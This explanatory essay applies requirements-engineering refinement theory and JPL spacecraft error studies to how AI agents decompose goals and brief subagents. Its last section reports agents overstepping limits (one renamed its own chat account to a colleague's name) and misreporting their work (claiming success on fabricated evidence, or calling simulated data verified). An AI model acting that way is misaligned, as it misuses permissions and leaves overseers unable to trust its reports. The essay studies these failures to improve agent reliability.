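# Where specification errors enter when AI agents decompose goals into subtasks

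## What makes a decomposition correct?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its instructions, acts through a tool (such as a web search, a shell command or a file edit), reads the result and decides what to do next. A large goal, such as moving a company's data or auditing a year of accounts, takes more than one action, and the person who sets it usually leaves the agent to divide it. This division is called a decomposition. Subgoals are the conditions that should together achieve the larger goal, and subtasks are the pieces of work that should bring about those conditions. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with turning a system's purposes into precise instructions, has studied the same step in human projects since the 1970s. Its researchers call the step refinement and have defined exactly when a refinement is correct.

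### How an agent divides a request

In the simplest arrangement, a single agent writes a plan or to-do list and works through it in one conversation, where the user's request stays in view. This is often enough. According to Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems*, some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. Using several agents also typically takes 3 to 10 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, for an equivalent task. Several agents are worth the extra tokens when irrelevant material would crowd out what a single agent needs to keep in view, when parts of the work can run in parallel, or when the parts need different tools.

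When several agents share the work, an orchestrator divides the goal and hands subtasks to subagents. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates subagents automatically, the orchestrator can only act directly, delegate a subtask, or finish. When it delegates, it sets the subagent's instruction, context, tools and model. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, notes that mainstream coding products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support delegating subtasks to subagents.

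According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent development kit, a new subagent receives its own standing instructions, the project's notes file, the definitions of its tools, and the prompt that the orchestrator wrote for it. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation, which includes the results of the orchestrator's earlier tool calls. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes the same isolation in a team of agents that writes machine-checkable proofs, but there the orchestrator can attach background notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false. *SemaClaw* (2026) calls the interface between orchestrator and subagent "fundamentally a prompt", which the subagent interprets in light of its own role.

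That prompt, the subtask brief, is a specification because it tells the subagent what to carry out. The orchestrator, not the user, writes it from its own reading of the request, and the subagent works from the brief instead of the request. Where subagents can call subagents of their own, as *Orchestral AI* (2026) allows, the next level works from a brief based on a brief. Human projects have a similar structure. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, observed that requirements implement goals in much the way that programs implement a design. Each level in between therefore implements the level above and specifies the level below, and every division is another chance to specify the wrong thing. Some teams are now very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof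 of Fermat's Last Theorem.

In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on a weblog, Anthropic's engineers recommend that each brief contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Anthropic's later *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is consistent with this advice, observing that agents cooperate efficiently to the extent that they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. But both sources address briefs individually, and a set of excellent briefs can still fail, taken together, to specify what the user asked for.

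### A constructed example

Suppose a company asks an agent to move all customer records to a new database by Friday without interrupting customers' access to their accounts. The agent plans four subtasks: export the records, convert them, import them, and switch over to the new database.

| Subtask | Subgoal it should achieve |
|---|---|
| Export | Every customer record in the old database is in an export file |
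| Convert | Every record in the file is in the new database's format |
| Import | Every converted record is in the new database |
| Switch over | The company's website and apps use the new database |

The left column names actions, and the right column names states of the world. Van Lamsweerde's 2003 lecture slides *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* warn against confusing the two and suggest using a past participle for the goal ("records exported") and an infinitive for the operation ("export records"). An agent's to-do list normally has only the left column, so the agent can tick off "import" when the import script has finished, whether or not every record arrived.

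The plan looks sensible, and many managers would approve it. Whether it achieves the goal is hard to tell from reading it.

### Goals, alternatives and assumptions

The vocabulary for that question comes largely from KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), a method that Axel van Lamsweerde, Emmanuel Letier and others developed at the Université catholique de Louvain. KAOS distinguishes goals, which prescribe what someone wants to hold, from domain properties, which describe what holds whatever the system does. The difference matters in practice because people can negotiate, weaken or reprioritise goals but not domain properties, as van Lamsweerde points out in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*.

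In KAOS, an Achieve goal requires that a condition eventually hold, and a Maintain goal requires that a condition keep holding. The migration request contains both, since the records must be in the new database by Friday and the accounts must stay usable throughout. KAOS also has soft goals, such as keeping the cost low, which a system can satisfy to varying degrees. The conditions for a correct decomposition apply only to goals that are either met or not met.

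An AND-decomposition divides a goal into subgoals that together suffice to achieve it. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, give the example of a mine that must not flood. The pump must be on when the water is too high, and this goal has three subgoals: a sensor detects high water, the controller turns the pump switch on when the sensor has detected high water, and the pump runs when the switch is on.

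An OR-decomposition offers alternatives. To prevent train collisions, a railway can keep two trains from ever occupying the same block of track, or it can keep every train a worst-case stopping distance from the next. Either will do. Van Lamsweerde's slides caution that a division into cases looks similar and is really an AND. A library that wants to satisfy book requests lends a copy when one is available, and when none is, makes sure that one will be due back soon. A planner who took these for two options and chose the first would fail every reader who came when the shelf was empty. (The AND/OR notation itself came from artificial intelligence. Van Lamsweerde's survey *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Guided Tour* traces it to work on problem reduction published in 1971.)

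Refinement stops when a single agent can take responsibility for each remaining subgoal. "Agent" here covers people and devices as well as software. If the responsible agent is part of the system under construction, the subgoal is a requirement. If it belongs to the environment, the subgoal is an assumption, and van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, stress that in general nobody can enforce an assumption. Their illustration goes back to a real aircraft incident. Reading "⇒" as "whenever the left side holds, so does the right":

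- Goal: MovingOnRunway ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled
- Assumption: MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning
- Requirement: WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled

The designers need both lower lines to derive the upper one. On a wet runway the plane can aquaplane, moving while its wheels stand still. The software can then fully meet its requirement and still leave reverse thrust off. Requirements engineers call such a condition an obstacle.

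The autopilot can't simply be given the original goal, because it cannot sense whether the plane is moving on the runway. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that there are exactly five situations in which an agent cannot realise a goal: the goal mentions something the agent cannot observe, constrains something it cannot control, depends on the future, becomes impossible under some outside condition, or leaves the agent free to put it off forever. The first is easy to reproduce with a language model. A subagent told to "import the records the customer cares about" cannot see which records those are unless the orchestrator has passed that information on.

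### The three conditions

G stands for the goal, G1, …, Gn for the subgoals, and Dom for the known domain properties. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", which is to say that what is on its right is true in every possible course of events where everything on its left is true. The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail". Van Lamsweerde counts a decomposition as correct if and only if it meets three conditions.

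1. Completeness: {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊨ G. If all the subgoals hold, the facts of the domain guarantee the goal.
2. Consistency: {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊭ false. The subgoals do not contradict one another or the facts, so at least one possible course of events satisfies them all.
3. Minimality: for each i, the other subgoals together with Dom ⊭ G. Take any one subgoal away and the guarantee is gone.

The mine pump decomposition is incomplete without its third subgoal, that the pump runs when its switch is on. If the water is high, the sensor works and the controller turns the switch on, but the motor has burnt out, both remaining subgoals hold and the mine floods. One imaginable case like this is enough to show that a decomposition is incomplete, and it usually suggests what is missing. Showing that a decomposition is complete requires a proof that rules out all such cases.

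The first condition, completeness, is useless without consistency. Contradictory statements entail everything, so an impossible plan would count as complete for any goal. But consistency rules out only logical contradictions, and consistent goals can still conflict in some circumstances. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's 2003 paper gives the example of a nuclear plant whose safety injection signal must be on exactly when the water pressure is low, and off during normal start-up and cool-down. These two goals are logically consistent because the pressure might always stay high during those phases. If it drops, however, no controller can satisfy both goals. Van Lamsweerde and Letier resolve the conflict by writing the exception into the first goal.

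A decomposition that breaks the minimality condition produces unnecessary requirements. This is the mildest of the three faults, and sometimes the requirements only seem unnecessary. An extra backup before the import adds nothing to the guarantee, because the formula assumes that every subgoal is achieved. A careful engineer would keep the backup anyway, because it serves a different goal, which is that the company can recover if something goes wrong. In *Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde accordingly counts a requirement as pertinent if the argument for at least one goal uses it.

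The same paper explains how the conditions work over several levels. Each decomposition supplies an argument of the form {subgoals, domain properties} ⊨ parent goal, and one can chain these arguments from the bottom of the tree to the top. If every link is complete, the lowest subgoals together guarantee the highest goal. A single incomplete link removes that guarantee, however careful the work below it. In a team of agents several levels deep, an early mistake by the orchestrator can therefore mean that hundreds of subagents complete their subtasks flawlessly without achieving the highest goal.

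Whether a decomposition is correct depends on the domain properties, Dom. A false statement in Dom can make a bad decomposition pass, because the entailment still holds formally. This is one of the main concerns of *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies KAOS to machine-learning systems. It argues that failures often arise because assumptions about the domain are too vague, turn out to be false, or stop being true as the world changes, and that faulty implementation is only one of the causes.

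### The right goal, and the right execution

A decomposition can meet all three conditions even when G itself is wrong. Suppose the company's manager wrote "all customer records" but meant only those of current customers, because the company has promised to delete the data of those who left. An agent could decompose the written goal completely, consistently and minimally, and still move thousands of records that should no longer exist. The written goal lacks adequacy, meaning that it doesn't express what the manager wanted. Van Lamsweerde's slides list adequacy separately from completeness and consistency, and mark a failure of any of the three as critical. Van Lamsweerde's keynote *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice* abbreviates the aim as WYGIWYW, "What You Get Is What You Want".

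The theory offers questions for judging adequacy, which can't be calculated because one side of the comparison is in someone's head. Asking how a goal could be achieved yields its subgoals, and asking why anyone wants it yields the goal above it. If the agent asks why the deadline is Friday and learns that the licence for the old database expires that night, it knows that the deadline is hard and that a short extension of the licence might serve the company just as well.

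If the orchestrator chooses a wrong subgoal, its decomposition is incorrect. The subagent that receives this subgoal has no G to compare it with, so it treats the subgoal as its goal and may decompose it perfectly. The subagent can use logic alone to find gaps that make its own plan inadequate, but it needs information from higher in the tree to find that its assignment is mistaken.

A specification error is a difference between what someone wanted and the instructions an agent gets in the request, the plan or a brief. An execution error is a failure to carry out those instructions correctly. If the import brief specifies every record in the file and the subagent's script skips 200 of them, the subagent has made an execution error. If the company wanted every record but the brief specifies only those of "active customers", and the subagent imports exactly those, the brief contains a specification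 error and the subagent has made no execution error.

The line between specification and execution errors is less clear with agents than with software from a contractor. One could call a bad brief the orchestrator's failure to execute the user's request. It counts as a specification error here because another agent takes the brief as its instructions, and checking that agent's work against the brief won't reveal the brief's error. An error in the plan that a single agent writes for itself counts for the same reason. Errors that follow from vague briefs are even harder to classify. If a subagent told to "import the customer data" leaves out the payment histories, it has followed one reasonable reading, and two reviewers could fairly disagree about whose error it was.

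### Does the theory fit language models?

Two 2026 papers question whether older decomposition methods suit agents built on language models. According to *4D-ARE* (2026), those methods assumed software agents that behave consistently, treated obstacles as exceptions, and produced specifications for code. Language models, by contrast, are probabilistic, need prohibitions among their primary instructions, and are configured through prompts. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) argues that KAOS and similar methods assumed rational agents whose reasoning an engineer had built by hand, whereas today's agents are shaped by prompts and tool descriptions and choose tools more than they make plans.

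Part of this is unfair to KAOS. Its agents include ambulance crews and pilots, and its study of obstacles exists because agents do unexpected things. It also includes prohibitions, as Avoid goals; one of van Lamsweerde's examples is that the system never disclose sensitive information. An orchestrator that divides a request into subtasks at run time is making a plan in the sense the theory needs. Most importantly, the three conditions relate statements to one another, so whether four subgoals entail a fifth statement does not depend on who will carry them out.

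Two difficulties remain. The first is that entailment is exact only between exact statements, and requests and briefs are written in ordinary language. The second is that, in Letier and van Lamsweerde's definition, an agent is responsible for a goal only if every possible run of that agent stays within what the goal allows, and nobody can promise that of a language model. A subgoal given to a subagent is nominally a requirement, but the orchestrator can only check afterwards whether it was met. It can't enforce the subgoal, just as the aircraft's designers couldn't make the wheels turn.

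### Where an error can enter

The written task can diverge from what the user wants at four points in an agent's run. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer work such as filing expense reports, tests a framework that happens to separate these points well. An orchestrator works out the user's intention and writes an instruction for each subtask, a series of solver agents carries out the instructions, and a post-processor handles what is left.

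- Reading the request. The agent settles on a G. In the migration, it decides what counts as a customer record and what "use their accounts" includes. An error here is one of adequacy.
- Choosing the subgoals. The agent settles on G1, …, Gn, and with them, usually without writing it down, on what it takes to be true of the domain. Here a decomposition becomes incomplete, inconsistent or wasteful.
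- Writing the briefs. The orchestrator may have the right subgoal and still describe it badly, or leave out a fact that the subagent has no other way of learning. An agent that works alone mostly skips this step.
- Combining the results. A subagent in Claude Code returns only a summary of its work, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains, and from such summaries the orchestrator decides what to do next and whether the goal is achieved. If the import subagent reports 40,000 records imported and the orchestrator never compares that figure with the number exported, it may write the switch-over brief on the strength of an import that is not finished.

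## Where do specification errors come from when people write the specification?

Only records of real projects can show which of the possible entry points for errors are the most common. Some of the most detailed records come from spacecraft projects. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates many of NASA's planetary probes, file a report when a system behaves unexpectedly, and later add the cause and what they changed in response. Robyn Lutz, a software engineer there, published a series of studies of such records between 1993 and 2004.

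### Three steps back from a fault

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) examined errors that engineers had found in the software of the Voyager and Galileo probes during integration and system testing, when the parts first have to work together. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz wanted to know why the safety-related errors had not been found earlier.

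The method was to trace each error back in three steps, starting with the program fault, meaning the defect in the software. The second step was to find the human error that caused the fault, such as misunderstanding an interface specification. The third was to find the flaws in the process that made the human error likely, such as poor communication between systems engineers and programmers.

Specification errors and execution errors can produce the same faulty code, so the code alone doesn't show which one occurred. Suppose a program accepts an impossible temperature reading. The programmer may have forgotten a check that was in the requirements, which is an execution error. Or the requirements may have left out the fact that the sensor can send such readings, which is a specification error.

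Lutz sorted the program faults into four types:

- Behavioural faults: the software performs a required function, but wrongly.
- Operating faults: a required operation is missing, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- Conditional faults: a condition or limit has the wrong value.
- Interface faults: the software interacts incorrectly with another part of the system.

Behavioural faults accounted for 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, probably of the functional faults (the first three types together) rather than of all safety-related errors. Conditional faults were especially dangerous, with a 73% chance of being safety-related.

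The functional faults arose mainly because people didn't know about a requirement or didn't understand it. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other groups, often between programmers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team.

At the third step, the most common source of functional faults was a requirement that nobody had identified. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements, which are a subset of the 209 errors. Lutz traced the interface faults to hardware whose behaviour no one had documented and to interface specifications that teams had not written down or not passed on. The programmers were working from incomplete information and false assumptions about the environment, much like the aircraft designers who assumed that a moving plane's wheels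 would be turning.

Errors that were not safety-related more often began in the design phase, so the safety-related errors tended to start earlier. A much later review by spacecraft engineers, described in a NASA article (2013), similarly traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, rather than to coding errors, though that count does not separate requirements from design.

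### Requirements that nobody had before launch

Ten years after the first study, *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) examined what goes wrong after testing. It covers the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight, including Galileo, the Saturn probe Cassini and two probes that failed at Mars. Most of the reports led to changes in procedures, documentation or software on the ground. In 44 cases, engineers changed the software on board. Fifteen of these changes corrected only the code, nine corrected the design logic, and eleven introduced a new requirement. The rest included faulty patches and unclassified cases.

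The surprise was that all eleven requirements were new. In none of these cases did the engineers replace a requirement that had been wrong.

Seven of the eleven dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, a cloud of debris interfered with the instruments that determined its position. On another, both units of a redundant pair failed, which overflowed a message queue and forced a restart. The other four compensated for hardware problems. For example, a damaged solar panel could not deploy as planned, and noise from a nearby antenna corrupted some sensor readings. Since nobody could replace the hardware, the engineers changed the software instead.

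Nobody had written these requirements earlier because some depended on an unusual combination of circumstances and others on damage that had not happened yet. Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how a better requirements process could easily have prevented the changes. They still recommend analysing hazards and planning for contingencies, because rare events caused seven of the eleven changes and the consequences of missing one are so serious.

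They also suggest that testing had already removed the incorrect requirements, which would explain why only missing ones were found in flight. That seems plausible, because a tester can compare the software with a written requirement and notice that the result makes no sense, but has nothing to compare it with when the requirement is missing. If so, omissions should make up a larger share of the errors counted after each round of checks.

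A companion paper, Lutz and Mikulski's *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (2003), compared the same 189 reports with 326 from the testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers. Lutz and Mikulski each classified every report, looking for cases where people learned something about the requirements, and then settled their disagreements.

| What people learned, and what they did | Testing (326 reports) | Flight (189 critical reports) |
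|---|---|---|
| A new requirement, which they put into the software | 35 | 11 |
| A new requirement, which they put into an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| They had misunderstood a requirement, and improved the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| They had misunderstood a requirement, and changed nothing | 22 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 25 |

The four patterns together account for 20% of the test reports and 13% of the flight reports. Most surprises in these spacecraft fit none of the patterns, so not every surprise goes back to requirements.

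In 34 of the 90 cases, the software met its requirements, but the people working with it expected it to behave differently. In one case, testers wrongly assumed how certain heaters would behave during a mode change, and engineers then added another component's requirement to turn the heaters off at that point to the design documentation. On one spacecraft, the command to "deploy" an instrument cover closed it, and the command to "stow" it opened it. No requirement was missing or wrong in these cases, and the information existed, but the person who needed it didn't know it.

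Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, extended the test data to 463 reports. The new requirements found in testing came most often from subtle dependencies between software components or between software and hardware. For instance, one component had to wait for a motor to finish its first movement, which a team examining each part separately would have had little reason to consider. They also warn against dismissing a report because the software turned out to be right, since behaviour that surprises a tester may later surprise an operator.

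### Ordinary companies

Lutz and Mikulski cite a study of a more ordinary product than spacecraft software. Lauesen and Vinter examined 200 of the 800 defect reports available a few months after the product's release. About half involved requirements, and missing requirements were the most frequent cause.

The largest body of evidence comes from surveys. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 228 companies in ten countries. Respondents rated 21 problems taken from the literature, chose the five most critical, and described the causes in their own words. Incomplete or hidden requirements were one of the main problems, and respondents blamed them mostly on weak qualifications and lack of experience. An earlier analysis of the Austrian and Brazilian answers also found missing domain knowledge and unclear business needs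 to be common causes.

*Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports that 31 of 74 Brazilian organisations (42%) listed incomplete or hidden requirements among their critical problems. Requirements that were too abstract also received 31 mentions, but only 3 organisations ranked them first, compared with 12 for incomplete requirements. Communication problems were often mentioned too.

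These are opinions, and a respondent who blames a colleague's inexperience may just be complaining about a colleague. Offering a list of 21 problems also influences which ones people name. The spacecraft studies traced each failure to a cause, but they cover only one unusual industry. Omissions rank at or near the top in both kinds of study, and because the methods are so different, the finding is more credible than it would be from either alone.

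### Does late correction cost more?

Engineers often justify careful work on requirements by claiming that an error in them costs up to 200 times as much to correct after delivery as at the start. The claim goes back to Barry Boehm, whose 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* contains a widely copied chart of costs rising steeply from phase to phase. The intuition is reasonable, because changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, along with their tests and documentation.

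In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and did not find it. They compared the time teams needed to resolve an issue with the number of phases between its introduction and its removal. Their definition of the effect was demanding, because the time needed in a phase had to exceed the total for all earlier phases, which is roughly what happens when the time doubles with each phase. But in the overwhelming majority of their results, delay did not significantly increase the time needed.

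They also found that nearly every citation for the old claim led back to Boehm's book or related work, whose data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards. The individual data points are no longer available. Belief in the claim is still strong. Sixteen professional engineers were asked whether requirements errors cost the most to fix in production and the least early on, and their median answer was 5 out of 5.

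The other evidence is mixed. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not publish their data. A study of five NASA projects matched Boehm's curve. But NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Boehm's own figures also rise much less steeply for small projects than for large ones.

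The null result is limited because all 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a development method promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. Menzies and colleagues disclose this and argue that the method mostly helps teams record what they do. That may be so, but teams that log each defect by phase are probably more disciplined than most, and discipline could keep late corrections easy. The safest reading is the one they suggest, that the effect occurs in some kinds of project and not in others.

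How hard it is for an agent to correct an error late depends mostly on what it has done in the meantime. Suppose the export brief in the migration example leaves out closed accounts that the company must keep. If someone notices on Thursday, the agent can export them in a few minutes. If someone notices after the licence has expired and the company has wiped the old database, the records may be gone. A ratio of 200 to 1 is too high for the first case and too low for the second. A better reason to check a plan early is that some of its actions can't be undone.

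### What the human record predicts for agents

An agent's plan will probably lack a needed subtask more often than it contains a mistaken one, and its briefs will probably omit information more often than they misstate it. In the migration, a likely omission is handling a customer's change of address between the export and the switch-over. None of the four subtasks covers that change, so all four can succeed while the company loses the new address. Omissions will probably make up an even larger share of the errors that survive testing.

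Many omissions are probably facts about the domain. For example, an old database might truncate long notes when exporting them, and the person who has worked around this for years may not think to mention it. The agent's plan would then assume that every exported record is complete, probably without stating so.

Errors should also cluster at interfaces, especially where one agent passes a subtask to another. Lutz found that communication failed far more often between teams than within them, and a subagent that sees only its brief resembles a separate team. Lutz recommended dividing responsibility without dividing communication about the system, and encouraged informal contact between teams. Subagents are usually arranged in a way that divides both responsibility and communication. Measurements of what agents lose at a handoff can test this prediction.

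Supplying the missing fact won't always help, either. Lutz and Mikulski found that some critical anomalies in flight occurred because the people operating the spacecraft had a rule available but did not apply it, a cause they call "Information Not Used." Similarly, an orchestrator can attach a fifty-page manual to a brief, and the agent that receives it may still not apply the relevant rule.

### Where the analogy may fail

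Language models have different gaps in their knowledge than people do. The companies in the survey blamed inexperience, but a capable model has read more about database migrations than most engineers ever will. It doesn't know the specific database and company it is working with. It is therefore likely to omit fewer standard precautions than a junior engineer would, but about as many local facts, unless it investigates before it plans.

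A programmer who is unsure about an interface can ask a colleague, whereas many subagents cannot question the orchestrator until they have finished. However, an orchestrator can easily copy an entire document into a brief without misremembering it. It is hard to say in advance which difference matters more.

The flight software had also been reviewed for months or years before anyone counted its errors, so the missing requirements that remained after launch were obscure. A person may type a request to an agent in a minute, and the agent may plan the work in even less time. The omissions in that request and plan should therefore include obvious ones that any review meeting would have caught. Execution errors may be common too. Even on the spacecraft, more of the changes to flight software corrected only code than added a requirement, and these studies don't show what the proportion would be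 for agents.

Finally, it is easy in hindsight to blame a missing requirement, because after almost any failure someone can write one that would have prevented it. The engineers wanted a spacecraft that could keep track of its position, and nothing they had written covered clouds of debris, so the gap counts as a specification error. But anyone who classifies failed agent runs from their traces has to decide case by case whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to fill such a gap.

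## At what point in an agent's run do errors enter?

An agent can go wrong many steps before its run visibly fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory. It later sent its question to another colleague, Mike Chen, beginning "Hi Alex", and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

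The waiting is a symptom, and its origin is the agent's decision to rename an account. Someone who saw only the waiting might add a rule that ends a run after ten idle turns, which would save money but leave the server off. A rule against changing the directory would have stopped the agent from renaming the account. We can't tell whether failures come from specification errors or execution errors by counting symptoms, because that depends on where each failure originated.

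### Tracing 95 failures to their first fault

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the failure in each of 95 unsuccessful runs of six multi-agent systems. They define the origin as the earliest fault that led to the final failure, so a mistake that the agents later repaired doesn't count.

Of these runs, 88 come from Who&When, a corpus of 184 failures. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected the failures from 127 systems answering research questions (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). Engineers designed one of the systems, Magentic-One, by hand. Its orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. The CaptainAgent algorithm generated the other 126, each a team of experts that a manager assembled for one question. These teams ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

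Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated the traces. A separate instance read each trace in full, filled in 38 fields under a written protocol, and had to identify a specific step for every event. Wang and colleagues have not measured whether people would agree with Claude's labels, and they expect that a human check could change some of them.

They divide a run into phases, which describe what the agent is doing and can recur in any order.

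| Phase | What happens in it | Origins |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The system establishes the goal, limits and permissions | 13 |
| Deliberation and decomposition | An agent chooses or revises a plan, an action or a delegation | 24 |
| Execution | An agent issues an operation, such as a tool call, and carries it out | 34 |
| Observation | An agent interprets a result and updates its beliefs | 10 |
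| Verification | An agent judges validity, progress or completion | 9 |
| Recovery | An agent retries, replans or passes the problem on | 4 |
| Termination | The system delivers a result | 1 |

A second set of labels records what each fault corrupted first. In 71 runs, it was the agents' task and knowledge state, meaning their goals, plans, notes and beliefs about what a web page showed. All 24 faults that began in deliberation were of this type.

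Faults entered early in the Who&When runs, with the median origin 18% of the way through. The median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. But the CaptainAgent runs have a median of only nine steps, and 18% of the way through a run of that length is the second step. Always choosing the earliest fault as the origin also makes the median earlier.

For comparison, the human annotators of Who&When looked for the "decisive error" in each failed run. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would make the run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

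The step Claude marked as the error's origin matched the step human annotators labeled as decisive in 40 of the 88 runs. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it was earlier, the plan or the list of known facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. Strictly, the annotators should also have chosen the earlier step if correcting the assumption would have saved the run. Either Claude was too quick to blame the plan, or people reading a long log tend to notice the wrong action and miss the sentence that led to it.

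### Why only 4% count as specification faults

Wang and colleagues also sort the origins by kind. In 40 runs (42%), an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In 25 (26%), an agent fabricated something, for example by passing a tool the placeholder "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" as if it were a real key. In 10, an agent misread or dropped an observation. Coordination faults account for eight runs, tool interfaces for seven and the environment for one. Specification faults account for only four (4%).

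The figure is so low because the category is narrow. It includes a fault only if the brief was already defective at admission and the agent could not have known. That is a reasonable test of whether to blame the agent, but it excludes errors that a cleverer agent would have noticed, which are also specification errors in the earlier, wider sense.

The clearest additional cases are 10 of the 13 admission faults. In these runs, the manager of a CaptainAgent team gave its experts a garbled or substituted task, so the agents that answered never received the real question. The protocol classifies these as faults in coordination state because the handoff was damaged. Under the wider definition, each is a specification error in a brief. Including them raises the count from four runs to at least ten, just over a tenth of the sample. The total may not be fourteen because some of the original four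 runs could be among the ten.

The 24 origins in deliberation must include more specification errors, because a plan that leaves out a needed subtask or rests on a false assumption counts as one. But deliberation also covers choosing a single next action, such as which search to run, and the published counts don't separate the two. Some of the 34 execution origins could also be badly written briefs, since the execution phase includes sending work to another agent. These counts don't support a total for specification errors. They are clearly more common than 4%, but the data don't show that they outnumber execution errors.

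The ten garbled tasks are also better evidence about one design than about agents in general, because they all occurred in CaptainAgent teams and none of the 29 Magentic-One runs failed at admission. How much a handoff loses depends on how the orchestrator writes it, and experiments on handoffs can measure this directly. Misread requests had little chance to appear, because the tasks are benchmark questions with fixed answers and the runs included no user whom an agent could ask what a question meant.

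### Coding agents that work alone

When a single agent does the whole task, errors can't come from a handoff between agents. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 single-agent runs, 1,184 of which failed, on 89 command-line tasks. They combined three agent programs with seven models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people read each failed run and decided the final labels.

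The decisive error came at a median of step 7 in failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps. By about step 12, half of these runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

At step 2 of one run, GPT-5 tried to move into the folder that held a repository. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

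The most common cause of decisive errors (30.7%) was a false premise, meaning an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. In terms of the completeness condition, the agent worked from a false statement in Dom. In another 24.0% of failures, the agent lacked knowledge of the domain or the tools.

A further 14.9% fall under "specification neglect", where the agent ignored or forgot an explicit requirement. Despite the name, this category includes both specification errors, where the agent left the requirement out of its plan, and execution errors, where the agent planned for the requirement but skipped it.

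Zhao and colleagues class 57.9% of decisive errors as "epistemic", meaning that the information needed to avoid them was available but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it. The coding agent could often have found the missing fact by running one command, whereas the spacecraft engineers discovered some requirements only after launch. The benchmark probably exaggerates this difference, since its designers put each task in a self-contained environment and wrote tests for the result, while many facts about a company's database can't be found by running a command.

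Many errors in an agent's run follow from earlier ones, so counting every error would be a misleading way to find where the trouble starts. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first error in 2,518 runs, then used language models to classify 6,967 errors. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45.1% of the classified errors. Only 35% of these faulty actions were new errors rather than results of something earlier, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one.

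In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning. This figure is more relevant to where errors start, but it still combines bad plans with bad inferences made midway through a run.

It is easy to mistake fabrication for the origin of a failure when it is a symptom. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success on fake evidence in 26% of failed runs, but 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, so it was mostly a response to failure. Wang and colleagues name fabrication as the origin in 25 of their 95 runs, but their agents were older and their category is broader, since it includes placeholder keys, which are not claims of success. Still, a human check of their runs could usefully start with those 25.

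### Agents often had the evidence

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 60 runs (88% of the 68), it reached an agent but changed nothing. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Lutz and Mikulski's "Information Not Used" describes this pattern well.

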